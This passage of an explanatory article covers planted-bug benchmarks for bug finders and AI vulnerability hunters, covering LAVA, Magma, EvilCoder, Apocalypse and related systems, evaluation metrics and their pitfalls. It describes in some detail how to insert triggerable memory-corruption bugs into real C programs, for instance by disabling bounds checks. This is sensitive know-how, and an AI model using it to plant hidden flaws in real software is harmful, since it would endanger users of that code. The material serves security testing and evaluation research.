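# Planted bugs as a substitute for real zero-day discovery tasks

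## Why test a bug finder on planted bugs?

A planted bug is a flaw that someone deliberately adds to a program to test whether a tool or a person can find it. Security researchers use planted bugs to test automatic bug finders and, in recent years, AI models. Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary program contains, but researchers know which bugs were planted, so they can count how many of those are found and how many are missed. Researchers disagree about how well scores on planted bugs reflect the ability to find real ones.

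### Vulnerabilities and the tools that find them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take control of the machine. Many serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes beyond the memory it reserved for some piece of data. Developers introduce almost all such flaws by accident, and researchers call the accidental ones organic bugs to distinguish them from planted bugs.

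A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, contrast zero-days with N-days, which are already public but patched on only some of the affected devices. The distinction matters for testing because the patch for an N-day is a guide to the bug, so a tool that "finds" an N-day may owe its success to somebody's earlier work on the same flaw.

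The most common automatic bug finder is the fuzzer, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer starts with one or more seed inputs, such as a few valid image files for an image viewer. It picks one, alters it, and runs the program on the result. If the run shows something new, the fuzzer keeps the altered input to alter again. Usually this means new coverage, where the input executed code that no earlier input had reached. Because the changes are random, two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can find different bugs.

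Some memory errors do not crash a program. A read just past the end of its proper range may return a meaningless value, and the program carries on. Testers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, added checking code that visibly stops the program when a fault occurs. A proof of vulnerability, or PoV, is an input or script that triggers a vulnerability. AI agents can find one in a different way from a fuzzer. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's task into steps: understand the source code, infer what an input must look like to reach a given place in it, construct that input, run it and correct it.

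### What a real hunt cannot measure

Anthropic reported that it had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to identify thousands of zero-days over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 vulnerabilities in Linux from a single automated run that cost $1.2 million. Neither company can say how many vulnerabilities in the software it missed, because no complete list of them exists.

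Suppose tools A and B each search the same program for a day, and A finds 5 vulnerabilities while B finds 8. A tool's detection rate is the number it found divided by N, the number in the program, and its miss rate is the share it missed. If N is 10, A detected 50% and B detected 80%, and fixing what B found leaves only 2 vulnerabilities. If N is 400, the rates are 1.25% and 2%, and the same fixes leave 392. The tester sees only the counts 5 and 8 in both cases, so they can tell that B beat A on this program, but not how good either tool is.

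Results are also hard to compare across studies. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) point out in *Magma* that researchers often test their tools on different versions of the same program. If maintainers have fixed the bugs that one tool found, that tool will do worse on the newer version even though the tool itself hasn't changed. They conclude that nobody can compare fuzzers using measures that depend on an unknown set of bugs. They add that although a crash is generally evidence of a bug, a program that doesn't crash may still have bugs.

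The overlap between tools gives some hint of the total number of vulnerabilities. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If tool A finds 5 vulnerabilities, tool B finds 8, and 2 of them are the same, the same arithmetic gives an estimated total of 5 × 8 / 2 = 20. The estimate assumes that the tools search independently and that all bugs are about equally easy to find, and it leaves out bugs that neither tool can find.

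In practice, the overlap between the bugs that different models find can be tiny. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on a test in which the vendor Echo had three AI models search three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three. If most of these issues are genuine, each model missed many bugs, and the three together probably missed others, though the figures don't show how many.

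A list of known vulnerabilities lets evaluators calculate what fraction a tool finds, but only of the vulnerabilities on the list. *Antiproof* (2026), which presents a system that generates vulnerability detectors, reports recall (the detection rate) on two benchmarks of known vulnerabilities, where the system's best configuration reached 97%. For the zero-day search, it instead reports counts of candidates, working PoVs, and proofs that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Shi and colleagues object that recall on known vulnerabilities is biased because the list includes only what people have already discovered. Their example is CyberGym, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to reproduce one specific disclosed vulnerability and gives no credit for finding a different, genuine one.

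### Why counting crashes misleads

Fuzzing researchers have often counted crashes, which are easy to collect, but thousands of different inputs can crash a program for the same reason. To remove duplicates, the popular fuzzer AFL treats a crash as "unique" if the run took a step through the code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped a step that all earlier crashes had shared. Klees and colleagues give a toy example in which AFL counts two unique crashes for one bug, because the program calls the same faulty function from one place for inputs that begin with the letter "a" and from another place for all other inputs.

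They then measured how inaccurate the rule is in practice. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that turns a compiler's internal names back into readable ones, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classified as unique. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs behind these crashes, so the team built 812 later versions of the program, one for each relevant change, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing, the latest change had presumably removed the cause. The team used sanitizers to detect faults that remained but no longer caused a crash, and read each fix to check that it repaired only one bug. Nine bugs accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

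A rival rule, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It did far better, with 595 groups for the nine bugs, but about 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs. A researcher who kept one crash per group could therefore throw away the only evidence of a rare bug. One of the nine bugs accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for only two, and no single run found all nine. Such differences in frequency also undermine any estimate of the total number of bugs from the overlap between tools.

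Errors of this size can change which tool looks better. In the cxxfilt runs, AFLFast, a refinement of AFL, produced many more unique crashes than AFL but found only slightly more actual bugs. Chance alone would produce such a gap in crashes about once in ten billion times, and such a gap in bugs about once in fifteen. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) later reported in *SoK* that, on three programs, the fuzzer MemLock produced significantly more unique crashes than AFL but found three bugs where AFL found four.

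CVE counts and code coverage, two other stand-ins, have their own defects. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 discoveries claimed by fuzzing papers, each with an entry in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities. Only 43% were valid entries that maintainers had fixed or acknowledged; maintainers had ignored another 20%, 11% were invalid, and 26% were still closed to the public. *FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fuzzers that covered more code tended to find more bugs, but when two fuzzers were compared, the one that covered more code was often not the one that found more bugs.

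Klees and colleagues recommended measuring bug finders against ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which bugs a test program contains and which inputs trigger them. They saw two sources for it: old versions of programs whose bugs have since been found, and programs with planted bugs. They leaned towards the old versions because real bugs are more certain to be realistic.

### What a test corpus needs

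Few old bugs are in a form fit for testing. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) reports that an earlier team needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-annotated ones. Developers may already have tuned their tools to public bugs, and new exploitable bugs sold at the time for prices starting in the mid five figures. Small artificial test programs were plentiful, but many researchers considered them unrepresentative of real code. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) adds that known bugs may favour tools similar to those that found them.

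LAVA is a system that plants bugs in real programs automatically, and its developers drew up requirements for the bugs in a useful corpus. In the version that Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in their slides for *LAVA*, presented, there are five:

- The bugs should be cheap and plentiful, so that researchers can test often and discard a corpus after use.
- They should be realistic. The LAVA paper asks that they occur throughout a program's run, early and late, and that the code and data leading up to them be typical of real software.
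- Each should come with a triggering input, which proves that the bug exists.
- Only one input or very few should trigger it. A bug that shows itself on a large share of inputs is one that anybody finds by running the program.
- Its effect should be serious for security. LAVA's bugs make a program read or write outside the proper memory range.

Zhang and colleagues, who later built their own planting tool, add two requirements. A planted bug should give a clear signal when an input triggers it, so that evaluators don't have to guess which crashes are duplicates. The benchmark should also resist overfitting, which means tuning tools to one fixed set of test bugs.

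The LAVA slides also compare four sources for a bug corpus. They rate each source but don't define any of them. Presumably, "accident" means bugs found by chance and "search" means deliberately looking for existing ones. "Injection" and "synthesis" both create bugs for the corpus.

| Source of bugs | Cost | Realism | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | no rating | high | tiny |
| Search | very high | medium to high | low |
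| Injection | moderate | medium | low to medium |
| Synthesis | low | low | high |

Realism falls with each row as yield rises. These ratings are judgements by people who were building a system to plant bugs, not measurements. They concede that synthesis, which takes the least effort and yields the most bugs, is also the least realistic source.

### Four ways to plant a bug

Automatic synthesis, LAVA's method, adds code that corrupts memory when certain input bytes hold a chosen value. Restoring old bugs means putting flaws that developers have fixed back into a current version of the program. The benchmark Magma does this, and according to *The Impact of Magma* (2026) it now holds 127 bugs in nine programs. In language-model injection, an AI model edits a program to make it vulnerable. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if the program still passes its ordinary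 tests and a PoV works on the edited version but not the original. In hand-made challenges, people write the vulnerabilities themselves, as in the small programs of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic bug finders held by the US defence research agency DARPA.

A synthetic bug is a planted bug that never existed in the program's history. The bugs in Magma are planted but not synthetic, because developers once made each of them by accident.

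### The substitution argument

Hardly anyone wants to know how well a tool finds planted bugs for its own sake. Of the 150 fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 26 used LAVA-M, a set of four programs with LAVA's bugs in them, and those papers were meant to show progress in finding real bugs. The step from planted bugs to zero-days rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Planted bugs are about as hard to find as organic ones.
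2. The tool or model cannot recognise them as planted.
3. They cover the kinds of vulnerability that matter.

From these it follows that a score on planted bugs indicates the ability to find zero-days.

If planted bugs are as hard to find as the organic bugs in the same program, a tester can use the share of planted bugs a tool finds to estimate the share of organic bugs it finds. A tool that finds 60 of 100 planted bugs should also find about 60% of the organic ones. The tester can then estimate how many organic bugs the tool missed. If the same search found 8, the program probably had about 13, so the tool missed about 5.

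Planted code can carry marks that show it was planted. Bundt and colleagues mention plainly machine-generated variable names and data flows that do not fit the rest of the program. A bug finder that responds to such marks can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure, and so can one whose developers have adapted it to the benchmark.

Real software contains faulty logic, weak cryptography and many other flaws besides memory errors. A tool's score on memory errors indicates how well it finds those other flaws only if tools that are good at finding memory errors are also good at finding the others.

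The conclusion can be a claim about rates or a weaker claim about rankings. The claim about rates is that a tool which detects 60% of planted bugs will detect roughly 60% of unknown organic ones. The claim about rankings is only that the tool with the better score on planted bugs will also do better in a real hunt. This weaker claim can be true even if the first premise is false, provided that planted bugs are easier for every tool to about the same degree.

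## How does LAVA plant thousands of bugs automatically?

LAVA starts with a C program and a seed input that the program handles correctly. It adds to the program a few lines of code that corrupt memory under one rare condition, and it alters a few bytes of the input to meet that condition.

LAVA starts from an input it already has and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, which avoids having to calculate what input would trigger each bug. Simpler methods had not worked. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took bash, the usual Linux command shell, and replaced a text-copying function that respects a length limit with one that doesn't, bash crashed immediately. If such a change does leave the program running, nobody knows which input would reach the faulty code, or whether any would. The researchers also considered removing the checks that guard against errors, but calculating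 which input would then get through takes a lot of computing for each bug.

### Finding spare bytes in the input

LAVA runs the program on the seed input inside an emulator, software that imitates a whole computer. It gives each byte of the input its own label, and whenever the program copies a byte or computes something from it, the label passes to the result. This technique, called dynamic taint analysis, shows which input bytes influenced any variable. It is slow, but LAVA runs it only once per seed input.

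The function below is a variation on the example in the LAVA paper. Suppose `a` holds bytes 0–3 of the input, `b` holds bytes 4–7, and `n` holds bytes 8–11. The call to `memcpy` copies `n` bytes from `src` to `dst`.

```c
void copy_record(int a, int b, int n, char *src, char *dst) {
    int sum = a + b;
    if (a != 7)
        return;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += src[i];
    memcpy(dst, src, n);
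    save(dst, sum);
}
```

LAVA looks for data that is dead, uncomplicated and available, which its developers shorten to DUA.

Data is dead if it has little or no influence on which code runs. LAVA measures this with liveness, the number of branches (choices between one piece of code and another) that an input byte has helped decide so far. The bytes of `a` have a liveness of 1 because of the `if`. The liveness of `n` rises with every pass through the loop. The bytes of `b` have a liveness of 0, so LAVA can set them to anything without changing the program's path.

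A variable is uncomplicated if it is close to a plain copy of the input. LAVA measures this with the taint compute number, which is the depth of the chain of calculations between the input and the variable. A direct copy has the number 0, and a result computed from several values has a number one higher than the highest number among them. For example, `b` has 0, while `sum` has 1 after the first line and gains 1 with each pass of the loop. LAVA needs a low number so that it can determine what to write in the file to give the variable a chosen value.

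Data is available if the program holds it in some variable at a recorded moment, with enough usable bytes for the bug, normally four. LAVA has no separate measure for this. In this function, `b` passes all three tests, but `a` and `n` fail because they are too live.

Measuring which input bytes influence a program's branches was safer than trusting the file format's specification. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran `file`, a program that identifies file types, on a Linux executable, several bytes that the specification marks as unused apparently influenced a number of branches, while the bytes that store the starting position of an internal table influenced none.

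### Adding the bug and testing it

Next LAVA looks for an attack point, a place later in the same run where a changed value could corrupt memory. In the original version this is always an argument passed to a function, either a pointer (a memory address) or a whole number. The `memcpy` call will do, and LAVA changes one line:

```c
    /* before */
    memcpy(dst, src, n);

    /* after */
    memcpy(dst + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, src, n);
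```

In C, a comparison equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The new code therefore adds zero to the address, and the program behaves as before, unless `b` is 0x6c617661, whose four bytes are the character codes for "lava". That number is about 1.8 billion, so the program tries to write to an address that many bytes past the intended one.

Often the spare data is in one function and the attack point is in another. LAVA then inserts a call to a helper function, `lava_set`, to store the value, and a call to `lava_get` to retrieve it at the attack point. For one bug in `file`, LAVA added code in one source file to store the first four bytes of the input, and code in another to corrupt a pointer with them. To trigger the bug, LAVA replaced those four bytes with "lava".

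Finally, LAVA rebuilds the program and runs it on both the original and the altered input. It keeps the bug only if the altered input causes the kind of crash that memory corruption produces. The original input never crashed a program in the team's tests.

LAVA finds far more candidate bugs than anyone can test, because testing each one requires rebuilding the program. The team tried 2,000 random candidates in each of four programs, using one seed input per program. The programs included `readelf`, which displays the structure of Linux executables, the `bash` shell, and `tshark`, which analyses network traffic.

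| Program | Lines of C | Candidate bugs | Confirmed out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 10,809 | 17,518 | 774 (38.7%) |
| `readelf` | 21,052 | 276,367 | 1,064 (53.2%) |
| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 192 (9.6%) |
| `tshark` | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 354 (17.7%) |

If the untested candidates work as often as the tested ones, the four programs could hold roughly 400,000 bugs. This count is generous because LAVA treats each pairing of a DUA with an attack point as a separate bug. The 17,518 candidates in `file` come from just 631 DUAs and 114 attack points. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argue that the rule is fair because a tool must analyze each pair differently, but bugs that share a DUA or an attack point are not independent tests of a tool.

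The method also adds real bugs by accident, because the code that stores a value sometimes uses memory the program has already released or a pointer it has not yet set. When a tool under test found some of these bugs, the team had to remove them and run the test again.

### How rare is the trigger?

Four bytes can hold 2³² different values, so if only one of them triggers the bug, a random value has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it.

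A fuzzer that runs the program 1,000 times a second, each time putting a new random value in exactly the right four bytes, would need about 50 days on average to trigger the bug. In a five-hour test, it would make 18 million attempts and have a 0.4% chance of success. A fuzzer that mutates blindly at the same speed, picking one of 1,000 positions in the file at random each time, would need about 136 years on average.

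These odds apply only to guessing. If the program compared the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte would lead to new code. A fuzzer that keeps inputs that reach new code could then find the bytes one by one, in about 256 attempts each, or 1,024 in all. The magic value also appears in the program itself, so a tool can copy it into the input. Bundt and colleagues later showed that this makes many LAVA bugs easy to find.

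Symbolic execution computes inputs instead of guessing them. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses an equation solver to find values that satisfy them. The solver can solve the condition `b == 0x6c617661` almost at once, but the tool has to reach that condition first, which is the difficult part.

### LAVA-1 and LAVA-M

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built two corpora and tried two well-known tools on them, a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool, whose names they withheld. One corpus, LAVA-1, consists of 69 versions of `file` with one bug each. *The LAVA Synthetic Bug Corpora* (moyix, 2016) announced the release, in which each version comes with an input that crashes it.

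The bugs in LAVA-1 vary in difficulty by design. Most trigger when a four-byte value falls within a range, which may be as narrow as a single value. In the other ten, called "knob-and-trigger" bugs, two bytes must match a fixed value, and another two determine how far the program writes beyond its memory, which must be far enough to do harm. Each tool had five hours per bug.

| Values that trigger the bug | Bugs | Chance for a random value | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
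|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 10 | 1 in 34 million | 0% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 11 | 1 in 262,144 | 9% | 9% |
| 2.1 million | 14 | 1 in 2,048 | 79% | 21% |
| 268 million | 12 | 1 in 16 | 75% | 0% |
| Knob-and-trigger | 10 | at most 1 in 65,536 | 20% | 10% |

In total, the fuzzer found 23 of the 69 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found 6. The fuzzer's results broadly match the odds of hitting each range by chance. Those odds don't explain the symbolic execution tool's results, because a solver can find a narrow range as easily as a wide one. That tool was limited by how far into the program it got.

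LAVA-M puts many bugs at once into each of four small Linux utilities: `base64` with 44 bugs, `md5sum` with 57, `uniq` with 28 and `who` with 2,136. Each of the 2,265 bugs needs a single four-byte value to trigger it. In five hours per program, the fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found 27, with two in common. Together they found 41, or 1.8% of the total.

That percentage mostly reflects the results for `who`, which contains 94% of the bugs. The tools found 18 of its 2,136 bugs (0.8%), but 23 of the 129 in the other three programs (18%). Many of the bugs in `who` also share an attack point. After the symbolic execution tool found one of them, nothing directed it toward the next, which led to no new code. Some of the misses therefore result from how LAVA counts bugs. The tools were also those available in 2016, and later fuzzers find most of the bugs in LAVA-M.

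### Harder triggers and a monthly contest

The `lava_set` and `lava_get` calls are an obvious weakness because real programs seldom store four input bytes in a global variable only to compare them with a constant much later. *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system* (Sridhar, 2018) introduced two ways to make the path from input to bug more complex. It also added fake bugs as decoys alongside the working ones, and a program that rewrites source code to make it more varied. LAVA's data-flow mode developed from this work. In this mode, the target program passes the saved bytes from function to function in a local array, much as ordinary code passes its data.

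Bundt and colleagues then changed the trigger condition. In their multi-DUA mode a bug depends on three separate values from the input, *x*, *y* and *z*, and on a constant *C* chosen at random for each bug. The condition is one of these equations:

- *C*(*x* + *y*) = *z*
- *xy* − *z* = *C*
- (*x* + 2)(*y* + 3)(*z* + 1) = *C*

With the first two equations, a random guess still has a 1 in 2³² chance of succeeding. This is because in four-byte arithmetic, where results that are too large wrap around, exactly one *z* works for each choice of *x* and *y*. The equations are intended to require more than copying *C* into one place in the input.

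But the equations have easy solutions. In the second one, setting *y* to 1 and *z* to 0 leaves *x* = *C*, the same simple comparison as in the original LAVA. Bundt and colleagues saw fuzzers simplify an equation this way for a bug in `tcpdump`, a network analysis program. The intended solution used three values made of printable characters, but several fuzzers set two of them to 0 or 1 and solved for the third.

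LAVA can also plant coverage bugs, which have no trigger condition and crash the program whenever an input reaches them. It takes a collection of inputs, such as everything a fuzzer has produced so far, finds the code they execute, and puts bugs in adjacent code that none of them reach. LAVA therefore has no input that triggers these bugs, and for a given bug there may not be one.

The LAVA team wanted a steady supply of new programs to guard against overfitting. In slides from May 2016, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues were already planning a continuous online competition. *AutoCTF*, by Hulin, Davis and colleagues, was a forerunner. It used automatic planting to make challenges for capture-the-flag contests, where teams attack and defend programs in real time. Until then, experts had written each challenge by hand.

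The Rode0day competition started in May 2018 and ran monthly. Fasano, one of its organisers, reports that in the first year they planted thousands of bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug finders. The organisers supplied some programs only in compiled form and released the source code afterwards. The 55 challenges in the archive that Bundt and colleagues used come from only 12 original programs. `file`, for example, appeared at least three times, with 72, 133 and 103 bugs. LAVA planted most of the bugs, people wrote some by hand, and another planting system, Apocalypse, supplied one challenge.

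### Other ways to plant synthetic bugs

*EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020; first presented in 2016) describes a system that plants bugs by weakening existing code, whereas LAVA adds new code. The system analyses source code without running it. It starts from sensitive operations such as `memcpy` and traces their data backwards. If the data comes from something a user controls, such as a file or a network connection, EvilCoder looks for the checks along the way and disables one. Suppose a program reads a length from a file, stops if the length is above 256, and otherwise copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space. EvilCoder might change the limit to 512, or move the check to where it has no effect.

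The result looks like a mistake a programmer might make, and it has no magic value. But EvilCoder doesn't supply a triggering input or show that one exists. Pewny and Holz argue that one usually should exist, since a check would be pointless if no input could fail it. Cautious programmers do write pointless checks, however, and Pewny and Holz acknowledge that their argument assumes they don't.

Pewny and Holz offer one confirmed case of EvilCoder planting a real bug. In 2004, the developers of libpng, a library that reads PNG images, fixed a known vulnerability by adding a check. The shortest route from the file to the dangerous operation contained 37 checks. EvilCoder found the one that fixed the vulnerability and disabled it, and an exploit already existed for the version without that check. They cannot say what share of EvilCoder's other bugs are real.

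Apocalypse, by Roy, Pandey and colleagues (2018), in *Bug Synthesis*, replaces LAVA's single condition with a chain of conditions. Like LAVA, it starts from one input and the path that the program takes on it. It prefers a long path with many branches, then picks several points deep in the code and adds a test at each. In simplified form, the added lines look like this:

```c
state = 1;                                            /* at the start */
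if (rate < altitude && state == 1) state = 2;         /* in one function */
if (climb == result && state == 2) state = 3;         /* in another */
if (state == 3) assert(0);                            /* stop with an error */
```

The program fails only if an input meets every condition in the right order. The conditions compare variables that the program already has, so there is no constant to copy. Apocalypse chooses the conditions by estimating how many inputs would satisfy the whole chain, and it replaces a condition when another would lower that number. In one set of programs, this search made the bugs take about 390 times as long to find.

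Roy and colleagues planted four bugs in each of 30 Linux utilities and gave two tools an hour per program. KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, found 31% of the bugs, and the fuzzer AFL found 38%. Both tools missed 47%. On nine of the programs they also planted LAVA bugs, of which KLEE found 80% and AFL 41%, compared with 30% and 47% of their own Apocalypse bugs in the same programs. They conclude that their bugs are more natural than LAVA's because the two tools find them at closer rates. But that follows only if organic bugs are also about equally easy for both tools, which the experiment didn't measure. Their bugs are also artificial in that they end in a deliberate error stop instead of corrupted memory.

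*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) describes Bug-Injector, which inserts bugs from templates to test static analysers, tools that look for bugs in code without running it. Each template contains faulty code with blanks for the variable names, and a precondition that makes the code go wrong. One template copies data to an address and requires that the address be zero, which is never a valid place to write. Bug-Injector runs the program's own tests and records the values of its variables at every statement. It then searches the recordings for a point where the precondition holds and inserts the code there, using the program's variables. In the search tool `grep`, for example, it found a pointer that was zero at one point in a real run.

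Every such bug comes with an input that makes the program execute it, and a new type of bug needs only a new template. Kashyap and colleagues converted 55 examples, each of a different type of weakness, whereas the original LAVA could plant only one type. They also dropped LAVA's requirement that few inputs trigger the bug, which they consider a requirement for testing fuzzers. They doubt that magic values resemble bugs in production software.

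Their `grep` example also shows the value of planting bugs in real programs. The template came from a Clang Static Analyzer test case, which the analyser passes, but the analyser missed the same fault in `grep`.

### The trade-off between reaching a bug and hiding it

LAVA, Apocalypse and Bug-Injector all plant bugs along a path that they have recorded. The program has already followed that path, so it can reach the bug, but the tools can't plant anything in code that the recorded runs never touched. With a single file of network traffic as its seed input, LAVA found places for bugs in only 122 of the 1,272 source files of `tshark`. Much of the rest handles network protocols that weren't in the recorded traffic.

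A fuzzer that starts from the same or a similar seed input reaches that code straight away and only has to satisfy the trigger condition. It executes the whole run, often in a fraction of a second, so a bug near the end is no harder to reach than one near the beginning if the seed input leads past both. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues nevertheless stressed in their slides that LAVA's bugs mostly lie far along in a program's run, and suggested that some easier ones might be needed.

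EvilCoder's bugs and the coverage bugs avoid this limit, since they can be placed in code that no recorded run has reached. But some of them may be impossible to trigger, which makes the count of misses unreliable. Suppose a tester plants 100 bugs, 40 of which no input can trigger, and a tool finds 30. Its score is 30%, although it found half of the bugs that can be triggered. The tester can still rank tools, because all of them face the same 40 impossible bugs, but can't tell a hard bug from an impossible one. One Rode0day challenge, a program that decodes JPEG images, contained 97 coverage bugs, and the fuzzers that Bundt and colleagues ran found one of them across all their experiments.

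More varied seed inputs would help, since each records another path. The LAVA project, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues began, now aims to generate inputs that take branches fuzzers struggle with, so that it can plant bugs away from the main path. The main path is the code that fuzzers reach quickly and reliably from the seed inputs. Apocalypse uses symbolic execution to discover new paths, but bug finders use the same technique. Bundt and colleagues warn that a planter that depends on it can put bugs only where those tools can already go, so its bugs may not expose the places the tools cannot reach.

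## How are old, fixed bugs put back into current programs?

Developers of widely used open-source programs have fixed thousands of vulnerabilities, and the fixes are public. Undoing a fix restores a flaw that a programmer really made, in the same program. The benchmark Magma does this by hand, one bug at a time. A later tool, FixReverter, searches programs for code that looks like a typical fix and removes it automatically.

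### Undoing a fix in a current version

Magma starts from the latest version of a program, in which the developers have fixed all the known bugs, and puts selected ones back, a method called forward-porting. Hazimeh and colleagues decided against using the version from before the fix because an old version also contains other bugs, some of which the tester may not know about. An old version also tends to hold few known bugs. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, which uses old versions, averages about two per program.

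The person porting a bug starts with the bug report and the change that fixed it. A fix may be spread over several changes or mixed with fixes for other bugs, so they work out which lines fix this one. They remove those lines from the current version of the program and write down the condition that triggers the bug. They then insert a check just before the faulty code to record whether that condition holds.

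The example below is adapted from the Magma paper. All variables are 32-bit integers, and the input determines `width` and `height`.

```c
    /* the fixed program */
    if (width == 0 || height == 0)
        return ERROR;
    share = total / (width * height);

    /* the same code with the bug put back */
    magma_log(42, (width == 0) | (height == 0));
    share = total / (width * height);
```

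`magma_log` replaces the test that prevented a division by zero. It adds 1 to a counter of how many times the program has reached bug number 42, and it adds the value of the condition, 1 or 0, to a second counter. In the team's experiments, a separate program read the counters every five seconds.

The check must not help the fuzzer. With an `if` statement in the check, an input with a width of zero would execute new code, and a fuzzer would keep that input as a sign of progress. `magma_log` therefore runs the same instructions whether or not the condition holds. The condition uses `|` because compilers often turn the usual `||` into a branch.

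Magma also stops counting after the first bug that takes effect in a run, because one bug can set off another. Suppose a program copies a 16-character string into a 16-byte space. The zero byte that marks the end of the string doesn't fit and can land in a neighbouring variable that holds the string's length. If the program then divides by that length, it divides by zero, even though the input didn't set the length to zero.

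### Reached, triggered and detected

Magma records separately whether each bug was reached, triggered or detected. An input reaches the bug if it makes the program execute the faulty code, and triggers it if it also meets the condition for the fault. The fuzzer detects the bug if it registers a failure, usually because the program crashes or a sanitizer stops it. In the example, any image that gets as far as the division reaches the bug, but only an image with a width or height of zero triggers it.

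A tool can fail at each point for a different reason. In the Magma experiments, all seven fuzzers reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within 10 seconds but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. Constructing the right data was harder than finding the code, a difference that coverage would not have shown.

Some triggered bugs are also hard to detect. In CVE-2015-8472, an old libpng bug, two records of the size of an image's colour table can disagree. This causes no memory error, so a sanitizer reports nothing unless someone adds a check for the correct value. Other bugs use up all the memory and become visible only much later.

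Magma's records are only as accurate as the conditions people write for them. HexHive, the research group at the Swiss university EPFL that maintains Magma, explains that porters derive each condition from the developers' fix, which is often stricter than necessary. Magma can then record a bug as triggered when the input does no harm. This can also happen because later changes elsewhere in the program may prevent the crash. Magma can also miss a triggered bug. In the example above, a width and height of 65,536 each give a product of 2³², which wraps around to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program would crash but the check would not record a trigger.

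### What seven fuzzers found

The original Magma contains 118 bugs in seven programs and libraries, including OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the scripting language PHP. Hazimeh and colleagues have since added the scripting language Lua and the audio library libsndfile, and now list nine on the project's website.

Hazimeh and colleagues tested AFL, five fuzzers built on it (AFLFast, AFL++, FairFuzz, MOpt-AFL and SymCC-AFL), and Google's honggfuzz. They ran each fuzzer on each program in ten 24-hour trials and ten seven-day trials, which took 200,000 hours of processor time.

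In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43, though no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. All seven consistently found the same 17 easy bugs, while 19 of the 43 took more than 20 hours on average. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL performed about equally on most programs, and most of the small differences between their average bug counts could be due to chance.

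The top-ranked fuzzer depended on the length of the test. Honggfuzz triggered bugs fastest in the 24-hour runs, but over seven days MOpt-AFL triggered 11 more bugs, none of which honggfuzz found.

One of the libpng bugs, CVE-2018-13785, shows that organic bugs can have triggers as rare as LAVA's. For an ordinary colour image, the program multiplies the width by 3, adds 1, and later divides by the result. The result is zero only if the width is 1,431,655,765, because three times that number is 2³² − 1 and adding 1 wraps it around to zero. Unlike LAVA's magic values, that width appears nowhere in the program, so a fuzzer can't copy it. Only honggfuzz, AFL and SymCC-AFL triggered the bug, and SymCC-AFL was the fastest, probably because it can solve equations.

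### Why people port the bugs by hand

Magma's developers ported every bug by hand, and reviewers of the paper criticised this. Hazimeh and colleagues answer that about a third of the fixes affect more than one block, function or module, which a simple automatic method could not handle. Porters also rely on the discussion in bug reports to learn what the program's developers intended and exactly when the fault occurs. Someone would have to check an automatic tool's output anyway.

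Porting bugs by hand is also quick. HexHive reports that two undergraduates without security experience added over 60 bugs in a semester, at less than 1.8 hours per bug. The group estimates that an automatic method would take 5 to 10 person-years to develop. Five person-years, at about 1,800 working hours each, would be enough to port about 5,000 bugs by hand.

The 1.8 hours covers finding the faulty code, working out the condition, and adding the check. It doesn't include proving that any input can still trigger the bug. HexHive considers these proofs too much work to require in advance, so it plants bugs first and takes proofs from public reports or later fuzzing.

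This makes it hard to say how well the fuzzers did. When the paper appeared, 54 of the 118 bugs had a proof of vulnerability. The 43 bugs the fuzzers triggered in 24 hours are 36% of all the bugs but 80% of the proven ones. The 36% treats bugs that may be impossible to trigger as misses, while the 80% is partly circular because fuzzers produced most of the proofs. The paper's list of bugs marks only five proofs as coming from bug reports. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge that Magma may be skewed towards bugs that fuzzers can find, but this doesn't concern them because anyone who triggers another bug adds a proof to the benchmark.

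The maintainers have since looked for the missing proofs themselves. *Maintaining Magma*, a poster by Vaccino, Liu and Payer about a summer project, describes how they start with a working input, change some bytes, and use a debugger to see why the program doesn't crash yet. They had finished seven proofs and were working on five more. According to the accompanying summary, Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Maintaining Magma*, Vaccino removed bugs from the benchmark if they were impossible to trigger.

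### Which old bugs can still be revived?

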